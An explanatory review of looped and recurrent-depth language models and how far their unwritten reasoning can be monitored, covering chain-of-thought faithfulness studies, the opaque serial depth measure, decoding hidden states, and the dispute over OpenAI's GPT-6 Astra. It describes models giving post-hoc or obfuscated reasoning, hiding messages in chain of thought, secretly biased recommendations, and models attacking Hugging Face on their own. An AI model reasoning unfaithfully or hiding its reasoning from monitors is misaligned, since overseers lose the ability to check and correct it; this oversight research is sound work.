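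Young ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. When a hint had changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. These rates depend partly on how researchers count an acknowledgement. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three counting methods to the same 10,276 reasoning texts and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%.

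Some models look more faithful in tests without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where a model justifies an answer after the fact, and found rates of 13% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well here but badly with planted hints, so the two tests measure different failures.

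Unfaithful reasoning seems to be most common where a model doesn't need the text. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a simple classifier to predict five small models' final yes-or-no answers from their internal states just before they started to reason. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored at least 0.98 when the models' task was to spot anachronisms or judge social behaviour, but only 0.69 to 0.88 when it was logical deduction.

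Logical deduction was also the task where reasoning in text helped most. It raised the largest Gemma model's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%, but barely changed its accuracy on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues also pushed a model's internal state towards the wrong answer as it wrote. One model then supported its new answer by claiming that Lionel Messi was a basketball player. These pushes had much less effect on a reasoning model, so the results may not carry over to current systems.

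*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found a similar contrast in larger models. Removing one written step changed GPT-5.4's answer only 0.1% of the time when it judged whether a text was positive or negative, but changed DeepSeek-R1's answer 91% of the time on school mathematics. Because the models also differ, the task may explain only part of the gap.

Zhu and colleagues argue that a looped model's hidden steps are faithful because they cause its answer, whereas a chain of thought may only justify an answer the model has already reached. But the hidden layers of any network cause its answer, and this helps an overseer only if people can decode what the hidden states contain.

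The reply is therefore strongest for easy tasks, where a model can reach its answer without the text. On harder tasks, the model uses the text for some of its computation, so reading it reveals at least part of how the model got there. Loops let a model do more tasks without text, so on tasks that now require written reasoning, they would probably make that reasoning a less reliable record of how the model reached its answer.

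### Making a looped model write

A second reply is that looped models can still reason in text, as Nanbeige4.2-3B and the Thinking versions of Ouro do. The text then keeps a readable record of work too long to fit into the loops. Shorter work appears in the text only if the model tends to write it out, and training can weaken that tendency. Korbak and colleagues warn that penalizing length could lead a model to leave out important steps.

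Limiting the information each call receives is a stronger safeguard. In the 2018 experiments, the model that imitated the overseer received only questions and replies, never the full set of facts, so even with extra loops it couldn't have ignored the replies and worked out the answer from the facts. The final call in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' method was less constrained. It received the original question, so it could disregard replies that didn't fit an answer it was already likely to give.

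Separate contexts are a weaker safeguard when a model has learned the relevant facts in training. When a model is called to combine replies about the cost of two rail lines, its training may already have given it information about both lines and a preference for one. Separate contexts also lose much of the speed that looping was meant to provide, because the system has to make and read many small calls.

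### Splitting a doubtful answer again

An overseer can also check an answer without any record of how the model reached it. The overseer splits the question, gets fresh replies from separate calls, and compares the combined result with the original answer. This works equally well for looped and ordinary models. In the ten-level tree, following one suspicious branch to the bottom would take nine splits and 27 replies, while the whole tree contains 29,524 questions.

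However, the overseer has to recognise which reply looks wrong, and Ought's participants often missed faults even in two-level trees. Copies of the same model may also share a mistake, in which case the fresh replies would match the original answer and falsely reassure the overseer.

A fresh split also tests only the answer, not the reasoning that produced it. Suppose a distilled model secretly favours one railway contractor, but recommends that contractor only when its bid is defensible. Each recommendation could pass the check, so the overseer would have to compare many of them to notice the bias.

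The check can also reject correct answers. In Ought's experiment, the setting that let 9 false claims through also rejected 12 true ones. For six of those true claims, the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous for a small tree. One review made its opinion of a film clear over a whole paragraph, but no single sentence expressed it. Distilled models may also treat a problem as a whole, and loops give them more room to do so. If a fresh split doesn't support an answer, the model may be wrong or the tree may be too small, and the overseer may need a larger tree to find out which.

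## How much unwritten reasoning does looping allow?

Looping multiplies the longest chain of computation a model can do between two written tokens by roughly the number of loops. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined a measure of this length, opaque serial depth, in March 2026. In the larger Ouro model, four loops raise it from about 3,700 elementary steps to about 14,800. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000.

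### Turning a network into a circuit

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure sequential computation by breaking the network down into a circuit of very small operations, called gates. Each gate counts as one step and either combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. Adding up n numbers in pairs takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. Counting layers would be easier, but layers differ in how much they do in sequence, and it's unclear whether a rescaling operation should count as a layer of its own.

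Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, and replaces a negative result with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiplying | Adding | Replacing negatives | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
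| Whole network | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 |

The network does 24 multiplications, but only three of them lie on any one path from input to output, and the longest path has nine steps.

Different circuits can compute the same function f, and some are shallower than others. The definition uses the shallowest:

Depth(f) = the minimum, over circuits C that compute f, of the longest path in C

The circuit's size must grow at most polynomially with the number of parameters, which rules out giant lookup tables. Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, but any circuit that computes f gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. All the depth figures below are such upper bounds.

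### Marking what people can read

To measure how much unwritten reasoning a language model allows, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat all its forward passes as one large circuit, in which each written token connects the end of one pass to the start of the next. They then mark the points that people can read and find the longest path from one such point to the next. In an ordinary transformer, people can read every token of the chain of thought, so the longest unreadable path is a single forward pass over the longest text the model accepts.

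| Model | Layers | Opaque serial depth (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

For the smallest model, the bound is 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T steps, where T is the number of tokens in the context. At the maximum of 32,768 tokens, the second term adds only 120 steps. Most of the model's layers attend to only the last 512 tokens and take 169 steps each, of which 124 are rounds of addition. Depth therefore depends mainly on the number of layers. From the smallest model to the largest, the parameter count grows about 27-fold and the depth grows 2.6-fold.

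Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that calculates a bound from a model's code in seconds. It misses some shortcuts, so its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those worked out by hand. For a mixture-of-experts model with 28 layers and 11 billion active parameters, the program gave a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. Gemma has 20 more layers, which explains part of the difference.

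Deciding which points are readable takes judgment. One test is whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text at that point. Another is what training rewarded there. A model trained to imitate human writing will probably use words in roughly their usual sense, whereas training only required hidden states to be useful to later layers.

### Loops, recurrent networks and feedback

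How fast depth grows depends on where unwritten information can travel. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the length of each token's vector, T is the number of tokens, and K is the number of hidden thoughts. The formulas omit constant factors.

| Design | Where unwritten information can go | Growth of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Up through the layers | L × (log T + log D) |
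| Recurrent network | Up, or sideways to the next token | (L + T) × log D |
| Latent feedback across tokens | Up, sideways, and back down to the first layer | L × K × (log T + log D) |

With 60 layers and 1,000 tokens, the longest path is about 60 layer-sized steps in the ordinary transformer, 1,060 in the recurrent network and 60,000 with latent feedback at every token. The ordinary transformer's formula also applies to a looped transformer, with effective depth in place of the number of layers, L. If a model can store hidden states in a lasting memory, read them later and write new ones, depth has no limit by this measure, because each stored state can build on earlier ones.

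Some recurrent networks are much shallower than the second row suggests. Sheffield and colleagues give the example of Mamba, which normally updates a hidden state one token at a time. But another method computes the same result largely in parallel, so Mamba's depth is only moderately higher than a similar transformer's.

### A rule that developers can apply before training

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, published its own version of the measure in September 2026, and Sheffield and colleagues expanded it into a paper in November. Their main change is a more precise rule for what counts as readable. A point qualifies if it meets three conditions:

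- Pre-training taught the model to produce material there that people understand, such as text, code or images.
- The model can produce only tokens whose meanings come from that training, apart from a few special markers.
- The developers haven't changed the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data.

Coconut's continuous thoughts fail the second condition, as do new tokens that a developer adds for the model to reason with but gives no meaning. The third condition rules out a workaround in which a program would turn each hidden state into English-looking text and back again, making the text only a code for the state.

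A readable token also doesn't shorten the path of unwritten computation if the model passes a hidden state forward with it. A full-bandwidth transformer therefore has a high opaque serial depth even though it writes ordinary text. The same applies to Ouro, which can predict a token after every loop but passes its full state to the next loop.

Sheffield and colleagues also allow more powerful gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit values. A multiplication and the addition after it can often share one gate, and two 16-bit numbers fit into a single value. As a result, their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954 instead of 4,490, so depth figures are comparable only when they use the same version of the measure.

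For an ordinary transformer, their version gives approximately

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where d is the length of each token's list, S is the number of tokens in the context, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. The first term comes mainly from sums over the list and the second from attention's sum over the tokens. For Gemma 3 1B the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the detailed count. If a model repeats its whole stack, its depth is that of one loop times the number of loops.

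### Ouro and Huginn by the formula

The depths below are new calculations that apply this formula to the model sizes reported by Zhu and colleagues and Geiping and colleagues. The larger Ouro has 2,048 numbers per token and was trained on texts of up to 64K (65,536) tokens, so each layer application takes 44 + 16 + 17 = 77 steps. Huginn has 5,280 numbers per token and was trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, which gives 52 + 12 + 17 = 81 steps.

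| Model | Layer applications | Opaque serial depth | Share of 17,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro, one pass | 48 | 3,696 | 22% |
| Ouro, four loops | 192 | 14,784 | 87% |
| Huginn, 4 loops | 20 | 1,620 | 10% |
| Huginn, 32 loops | 132 | 10,692 | 63% |
| Huginn, 64 loops | 260 | 21,060 | 124% |

The Huginn figures leave out the matrix that combines the state with the input at the start of each loop. Including it would add about 14 steps per loop, or roughly 450 over 32 loops.

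The 17,000 in the last column is the ceiling that Sheffield and colleagues report for open models that reason in text. They would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that depth. Ouro would pass the ceiling with a fifth loop and Huginn with its 52nd. Geiping and colleagues ran Huginn beyond that point, and their highest GSM8K score, 47.2%, came from a version with averaged weights at 64 loops.

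This ceiling is generous. By the formula, an ordinary transformer with 16,384 numbers per token and a context of a million tokens would need 183 layers to reach it, so the model that set the record probably has an unusual design. Gemma 3 27B comes to about 5,300 by the same formula, and Ouro with four loops is nearly three times as deep as Gemma with a tenth of the parameters.

Running the same layers four times quadruples a model's depth at once. At the rate that Sheffield and colleagues estimate, ordinary scaling would take about seven years to achieve the same increase if training budgets keep growing as they have.

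A single layer application does far less than a step of reasoning. In experiments by Kohli and colleagues and by Berghaus and colleagues, a step of reasoning took between two and eight layer applications. At that rate, Ouro's 192 layer applications would be enough for 24 to 96 steps of reasoning before it had to write a token.

### Amplified systems and their students

An amplified system makes many calls, but if the calls exchange only text, its opaque serial depth equals that of a single call. Sheffield and colleagues apply this rule to any group of models that communicate in text. The ten-level tree with 29,524 questions therefore has the same opaque serial depth as one of its calls, and giving the model four loops makes the whole system four times as deep.

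This changes if the copies pass hidden states to one another. With independent subquestions, the longest chain in that tree has 19 stretches of work. If each stretch were one four-loop Ouro call and none of the messages were readable, the depth would be about 281,000.

Distillation doesn't change a model's opaque serial depth. A student that has learned to do ten written steps in one forward pass has the same layers as before, and Sheffield and colleagues count such training as no increase. After ten rounds of iterated amplification, the student may do much more unwritten work than it did at the start, but its opaque serial depth will be the same unless the developers added loops or layers. The measure therefore gives only an upper limit on how much of the tree has moved inside the model.

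Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies disclose when they distil from a deep model, because a shallow student might learn skills from it that it couldn't have developed on its own, such as hiding messages in its chain of thought. Developers who use heavily looped models to help train a shallower final model would face this risk.

### Depth that a model may not use

Depth shows how long a hidden chain of reasoning could be. The trained model may use only part of that depth, so a high figure isn't evidence that it hides anything. Huginn's depth rises from 5,508 at 16 loops to 10,692 at 32, but its score on SciQ, a test of science facts, doesn't improve. Ouro's depth reaches 29,568 at eight loops, but it solves fewer competition problems there than at four.

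The definition may not count the unused depth. Sheffield and colleagues accept a circuit that differs from the model as long as its outputs are materially the same. If Huginn's state has settled by loop 16, a circuit that omits the remaining loops arguably qualifies, and 5,508 would be the better figure. But it would be hard to show that the state settles by then for every possible prompt, so the full loop count is the safer basis for a bound.

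The measure also captures little of what a model can do in parallel. Doubling the length of Ouro's lists would roughly quadruple the parameters in each layer but add only four steps to the model's 77. Yet *Think Fast* found that models with more parameters can complete longer tasks without written reasoning. To capture some of this, Sheffield and colleagues propose a second measure, the total computation that one or more models do together without readable text between them. A large group of models that shared hidden states would score very high on it.

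Redwood Research suggests directly measuring what a model can do without a chain of thought, either alongside a depth figure or in place of it. Such tests reveal abilities that a depth figure can't, but the results depend on how well researchers get the model to try, and they are available only after training.

### Text that nobody can follow

Written tokens count as readable even if training has made them impossible to understand. Sheffield and colleagues chose this rule so that developers could calculate a model's opaque serial depth from its design before training it. As a result, a model with a garbled chain of thought can have the same opaque serial depth as one with a clear chain of thought.

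Training can also make readable reasoning less informative without changing the model's depth. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) reports that this can happen even when developers train only on final outputs, because a model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may start to produce safe-looking reasoning too.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a check for meaning that people can't see in the text. Researchers paraphrase the chain of thought and see whether the model's performance drops. If it does, the model may have relied on something in the original wording beyond its ordinary meaning, or it may just be unused to the new phrasing. To reduce the second possibility, in one version of the test researchers first briefly train the model on paraphrased text.

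A looped model that passed this check could be easier to oversee than a shallower model that failed it, even though ranking them by depth would give the opposite order.

### Long chains of trivial steps

Some designs have a high measured depth because of calculations that are too simple to hide any reasoning. Each of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 61 layers twice runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales 16 numbers from earlier layers. Each run takes 100 steps, for a total of 12,200 across the model. Because the procedure handles so few numbers and uses no learned parameters, Sheffield and colleagues treat the resulting depth as a flaw in their definition. Without these steps, the longest remaining path is only 25% shorter, presumably because other long calculations run alongside them.

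Kimi-K3 is a less clear case. It replaces some ordinary attention with a recurrent method that adds sequential computation, although much of it could run in parallel. Sheffield and colleagues find this extra depth somewhat concerning, but probably less so than the same depth from stacked layers.

They suggest that a better measure might give less weight to steps that involve little computation. This would lower DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score but hardly affect Ouro's or Huginn's, because each of their loops applies full layers that together contain billions of learned parameters. The unweighted comparison with 17,000 therefore probably makes looped models look closer to existing ones than they are.

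### When loops share a cache

All the figures for Ouro and Huginn assume that each loop keeps its own attention data. Geiping and colleagues also ran Huginn with a fixed number of storage slots, which later loops overwrite. With 32 loops and four slots, loops 1, 5, 9 and so on up to 29 write to the same slot, so the first loop for the next token reads data from the previous token's 29th loop.

This lets information pass from late loops back to early ones, as Ouro's shared cache does. Each new token can lengthen the hidden chain by 28 loops (112 layer applications) in Huginn and by 144 layer applications in Ouro. The next table uses the same formula to estimate the longest possible path after 100 written tokens.

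| Model | Each loop keeps its own data | Loops share data |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro, four loops | 14,784 | about 1.1 million |
| Huginn, 32 loops | 10,692 | about 910,000 |

With a shared cache, the usual argument that a model must write down long reasoning fails. The model still has to produce tokens, but they could be filler while the hidden chain of reasoning continues through the cache. Redwood Research's September version listed looped transformers only as a moderate increase in depth. The November paper adds a warning that depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens when the cache is shared.

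This design is attractive because it saves memory. On MTBench, a test of conversation, Huginn scored 5.86 with four cache slots and no retraining, compared with 5.63 in its standard form. That result shows that the model still works with a shared cache, but Geiping and colleagues didn't test whether sharing the cache lets it carry a line of reasoning from one token to the next.

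## Can people read the states inside the loop?

People can often read single words from a looped model's state, such as a number or country the model needs to reach its answer. But to check a step, an overseer needs both the subquestion and the answer to it. So far, researchers have recovered whole steps mainly from models trained to match written solutions and from small models on tasks where the researchers already knew every step.

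### Turning a state into words

The basic tool is the logit lens. The model's output layer normally turns its final state into next-token probabilities. Researchers instead apply that layer to a state from the middle of the computation and see which tokens score highest. This suits Ouro, which was trained to predict the next token after every loop. Huginn's state normally goes through two coda layers before the output layer. Researchers can skip those layers or include them, and the version that includes them is called the coda lens.

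Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, used both lenses on Huginn. They gave it small sums such as (9 + 8) × 2, told it to reply with the answer alone, and ran 16 loops. Huginn solved 19% of the 2,000 sums. On 100 of them, the two lenses gave very different readings of the same states:

| Layer of the repeated core | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First | Many numbers, such as 5, 3 and 1 | General words, such as "answer" and "clarification" |
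| Fourth | Unrelated words, such as "unity" and "friendships" | Almost only numbers, such as 6, 5 and 1 |

Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer is different because its output goes back to the first core layer after every loop except the last, when it goes to the coda. A lens that gives nonsense at that layer may therefore be the wrong lens, and the state may still contain useful information.

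Lu and colleagues then tested whether intermediate results appeared before final ones. A model that works out 2 × 3 + 1 step by step should reach 6 before 7. They took 67 arithmetic problems that Huginn had solved, all with single-digit results, and tracked how highly each lens ranked the intermediate and final results. Both rose quickly in the first few loops, with no sign that the intermediate result came first. At about the sixth loop, their order reversed in most examples, which could mean that the model was revising its answer. They found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning, but note that their tools might miss a subtler form of it.

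*Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, a smaller BlueDot Impact project from a 30-hour research sprint, reached a more optimistic conclusion. When Huginn added 732 and 359 (1091), the coda lens showed the third digit of the answer changing from 0 to the correct 9 between loops 22 and 23. This shows that a prediction can improve during the loops, but not how. Forgetting to carry the 1 would have given 8, not 0, so the change doesn't show the model working through the sum. The project covered only a few prompts and didn't test whether altering the states changed the answer.

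### Finding Italy in the second loop

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, used a more careful decoder. They first measured how small changes to the state at one layer affect the state at a later target layer, averaged over 1,000 texts. The result is a matrix, J, that translates the earlier state, h, into the form the target layer uses:

J = average of ∂h(target) / ∂h

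words = Output(J × h)

The larger Ouro model was given the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". In the first loop, the lens showed words such as "boots" and "shoe". In the second it showed "Italy", which isn't in the prompt, and the word remained in the third and fourth. For an easier question, about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, it showed "Paris" by the end of the first loop. For 47 + 38, "eighty" appeared from the second loop, but the full answer settled only in the fourth.

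The lens can also help explain a mistake. Asked which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002, Ouro correctly answered the lira. "Italy" appeared more often in its states with each loop, while "euro" peaked in the second loop. Huginn answered the euro, and "Italy" hardly appeared in its states. It had apparently not identified the country.

In this riddle, a reader can easily guess which subquestion "Italy" answers. In a long comparison of transit designs, the same word could refer to a similar railway, a supplier or a source of funding. The overseer would have to work out which, because the lens shows part of an answer without the question.

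What the lens shows also depends on its target layer. When Wang and Reid aimed it at Ouro's final layer, the lens showed only punctuation in the first three loops, but the concepts appeared when they aimed it at the end of each loop. Ouro ends each loop by turning its state into something close to a next-word prediction, and the next loop recomputes the concept. An edit to the state therefore lasted only if the researchers repeated it in every remaining loop.

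In Huginn, each lens worked over only about two loops, so the researchers needed a series of them. When the question asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, the lenses showed "Tokyo" from the second or third loop to the last. But Huginn seems to keep recomputing such answers from the question, which it receives again in every loop. When the researchers replaced the question with a similar one partway through, the model gave the new question's answer in all 30 trials, even when they made the change at loop 12 of 16. The old answer faded within about two loops. If Huginn's memory is this short in general, its loops are poorly suited to a long decomposition, which needs earlier replies to last.

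### When every step is known

The clearest evidence of ordered steps comes from small models that Sesodia and colleagues trained to follow hops around a ring. One model looped a four-layer block eight times, and they applied the output layers after each loop. The model predicted the node for that hop, and the probability it gave that node rose from 0.53 at the fourth hop to 1.00 at the seventh.

They also tested whether the model used these states. They took the state from a prompt with the same ring but a different starting node, copied it into the run partway through, and ran the remaining loops. In two of three models, a copy made after the second loop or later always led to the other prompt's answer. In the third, this held only from the sixth loop on. The state therefore determined where the walk went next.

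Looping may make steps easier to read than in an equally deep ordinary model. A model with 32 separate layers learned the task at a lower learning rate, but on a four-hop question, all four hops became readable only between layers 26 and 30. In the looped model, they became readable a few layers apart.

Sesodia and colleagues suggest two reasons why Lu and colleagues found so little in Huginn. One is that Huginn was trained with a random number of loops, which may make it less likely to assign particular steps to particular loops. The other is that Lu and colleagues used only lenses. Even in the ring models, the logit lens followed every hop in just one training run for each loop count, while trained classifiers worked more often. But classifiers need examples labelled with the correct intermediate result, which an overseer wouldn't have for a question nobody has decomposed.

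### How the state moves

Other studies measure how the state changes without decoding it. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four models for up to 128 loops. In Huginn and two others, each layer's output settled at its own fixed point. After that, the state went through the same sequence of values in every loop, so reading one of those loops would be enough. In the smaller Ouro model, the state kept drifting.

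Within each loop, the layers tend to go through stages similar to those an ordinary model goes through once, from its first layer to its last. Tools developed for ordinary models are therefore more likely to work on looped ones.

Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, trained a 12-layer model with three separately looped groups of layers. Each repeat of a group changed the state less than the one before, and the changes became small within five to ten loops. Going from one group to the next changed the state much more. Such measurements can help a developer decide when to stop looping, but the size of a change doesn't show what information changed, and even a small change may determine an important choice.

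*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models. In six of them, including all four versions of Ouro, the top prediction for 76% to 89% of answer tokens never changed after the first loop. In Huginn, only 33% were fixed after one loop, and it took 8 to 11 of its 16 loops to reach 90%. Harder mathematics problems caused barely more changes than easy ones.

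This seems to conflict with Wang and Reid's finding that harder questions take more loops. But Olszowiec and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in an answer, most of which are easy to predict from the ones before, while Wang and Reid followed the few that carried the reasoning. An overseer who monitored only the average could miss the token where an important decision took place.

The computation can also continue after the top answer has stabilized. *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (Luo and Yu, 2026) found that Huginn and Ouro often reach their final answer while the scores of the alternatives are still changing.

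### Do changing answers show faithful reasoning?

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the smaller Ouro model changes its answer between loops. They gave it 1,000 pairs of questions from Quora, many of them ambiguous, and asked whether the two questions in each pair meant the same thing. The second loop's answer matched the third loop's in 55.1% of cases and the fourth loop's in only 36.1%. A simple classifier couldn't reliably predict a loop's answer from the state at the end of the previous loop.

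In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which reasons in text, a similar classifier predicted the eventual answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began. Zhu and colleagues conclude that Ouro's loops, by contrast, help determine its answer. They call the disagreement between loops "precisely what a faithful latent process should exhibit".

A bias that shifts between loops could also explain the changing answers, and it is a simpler explanation than reasoning. With only two possible answers, unrelated coin flips would agree about half the time, so 36.1% agreement between the second and fourth loops is surprisingly low. But if the second loop answered "same" on a random 80% of pairs and the fourth answered "different" on a random 80%, they would agree on about 32% of pairs.

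Zhu and colleagues' definition of faithfulness requires the answer to change when someone alters an intermediate state, but they didn't alter any states in this test. Wang and Reid later altered states in the larger Ouro model and changed its answers in predictable ways, which is better evidence that the states matter.

### Signs that an answer will be right

The states might help predict a wrong answer even if nobody can read the reasoning in them. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained a classifier on states from a version of Ouro that solves logic puzzles in writing. The states came from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. The classifier scored 0.758 at predicting whether the answer would be correct, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's confidence in its own tokens scored 0.515.

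Part of this may reflect how hard each question was. On a second set of puzzles, confidence and simple facts about the question together predicted success about as well as the states did. But when Kirin compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the classifier still ranked the right one higher 74% of the time. A language model trained to judge the visible text did about as well. Much of the signal was therefore also available in the text.

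*Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) found a similar signal in Huginn and used it to select hidden reasoning that was more likely to lead to a correct answer.

In iterated amplification, such a classifier could flag replies for the overseer to split again, but it wouldn't identify the faulty step. It also has to be trained on questions with known answers, so it might miss errors on the harder questions that amplification is meant for.

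### Training states to match written steps

Developers could also make the states more readable through training. Fan and colleagues trained LOTUS so that its states after the last loop predict the tokens of a written solution. The output layer recovers most of the written steps from those states, and sometimes gives substantial probability to another valid step that the training solution didn't contain. A decoded step such as 3 × 4 = 12 includes both a small question and its answer, so an overseer can check it.

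However, LOTUS computes its answer from the full states, which may contain information that the decoded text leaves out. The decoded steps could all be correct while something else in the states determined the answer. To test this, researchers could change the part of a state that encodes 12 and see whether the final answer changes accordingly.

LOTUS's training also matches the steps only after all the loops have finished. *Enhancing Auto-regressive Chain-of-Thought through Loop-Aligned Reasoning* (2025) instead trains each loop to predict its own step of the written reasoning, so the second loop's output should give the second step. An ordinary model that writes its reasoning uses these predictions as a guide.

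If the training targets came from a decomposition tree, the decoded steps could be real subquestions and answers. Of the methods here, this comes closest to what an overseer needs. But the training rewards states that resemble the tree's text, and a model could learn to produce that text while using a different method to reach its answer. This risk would probably be greater on questions where the model knows a shortcut that the tree doesn't use.

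### Limiting the loops between tokens

A developer could also leave the states unreadable and keep the hidden stretches short. Zhou and Lu suggest treating the loop count as a budget for hidden computation and training only selected states against written steps. They haven't tested this conjecture.

Limiting Ouro to two loops, for example, would reduce the longest hidden stretch from 192 layer applications to 96. The model would then have to write more tokens to do the same sequential work, losing some of the speed that looping was meant to provide. The limit also doesn't control whether the model writes a clear subquestion or an uninformative word, so the developer would still have to train it to write useful steps.

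### Translating states into sentences

A second model might be able to turn hidden states into full sentences. Fan and colleagues trained a variant of LOTUS with such a decoder. After each loop, the decoder reads the corresponding block of states and learns to predict the matching written step. They used it only during training. At three billion parameters, the variant came close to the accuracy of written reasoning, but in smaller models it did worse than standard LOTUS.

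*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) studied models that reason in hidden tokens, somewhat as Coconut does. On logic problems, the models almost always gave the same answer without the hidden tokens, so decoding those tokens would reveal little about how the models reached their answers. Where the tokens mattered, the researchers could decode the expected solution in 65% to 93% of the correctly answered cases, depending on the model and task.

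That test requires a known solution. A second method looks for a chain of reasoning in ordinary language and verifies it without one. It found such a chain for most correct answers but for only a minority of wrong ones. Failure to find a chain could therefore serve as a warning, but the overseer would often have no text to examine when something had gone wrong.

Fluent translations can also mislead, because a decoder trained on good solutions might write the step the problem calls for, whatever the state contains. Researchers could check for this by altering the state and seeing whether the translation and the model's answer change together.

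### What DiffusionGemma's states contain

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) reports a test that could also work on looped models. DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, writes a block of text by starting with random tokens and revising them all together in up to 48 steps. Each step passes on the current tokens and, for each position, an average of the model's word vectors, weighted by how likely each word is.

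If nobody can read these lists, DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is up to 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the matching ordinary model, Gemma 4. The researchers therefore tried removing most of the information, keeping only the eight most likely tokens at each position, or only tokens with a probability of at least 3%. The model did as well as before on programming, mathematics and science tests. If the remaining tokens count as readable, the depth falls to 23,571, only 1.1 times that of Gemma 4.

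With the 3% cutoff, most of these tokens were guesses at the final text at that position or nearby. A reader can therefore see what text the model may produce, though not always why. Reconstructing how the model reached an answer is still hard, because all the tokens can change at every step and later parts of the text can influence earlier ones. Engels and colleagues found that DiffusionGemma's written output was about as informative to monitors as Gemma 4's.

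They warn that other latent reasoning models may not be as transparent. DiffusionGemma's design pulls its lists towards word vectors, and heavy training on outcomes alone could make those lists harder to read. Huginn has no such feature, and Wang and Reid report that directly decoding its states gives the word it goes on to write at only 15% to 25% of positions. Ouro is a better candidate for reading, because its prediction after the third loop matches the final one for 92% of tokens.

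Researchers could replace Ouro's state at the end of each loop with a mixture of its few most likely tokens and test whether its scores drop. If they didn't, and people could understand the tokens, Ouro's opaque serial depth would fall from 14,784 to about 3,700, the depth of a single loop. An overseer would see a few candidate tokens after each loop, but would still have to guess which subquestion they answered.

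## What did the dispute over GPT-6 Astra show?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its tests showed that the model was much harder to monitor through its chain of thought than earlier OpenAI models. The dispute over whether looping was the cause remained unresolved because OpenAI hadn't published enough about Astra's architecture for outsiders to check. The episode also led to proposals for limiting such designs and for what developers should disclose about them.

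### The report and the reply

The dispute began on 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, when the technology news site The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. An anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development had told the site that the model used recurrent depth. According to the story, the technique improved Astra's performance, but less of the model's thinking would be visible. Gizmodo reports that on the same day OpenAI published a blog post promising "additional chain-of-thought monitoring" for the model.

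Many safety researchers were alarmed. Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent one, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). ("Neuralese" means reasoning in a form that people can't read.) Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company seemed to be crossing "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry".

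Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank in Washington, called the move "potentially reckless". He pointed out that when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own in July, reading their chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They expected other companies to copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all.

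Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting weaker, but said the reasons didn't depend on changes in architecture. He blamed "confused reporting" and warned that it could set off a race toward models that can't be monitored. Hashim notes that Pachocki didn't deny that Astra used recurrence, and when asked for details, OpenAI only referred back to his reply. According to Kahn, Pachocki and several colleagues said that OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

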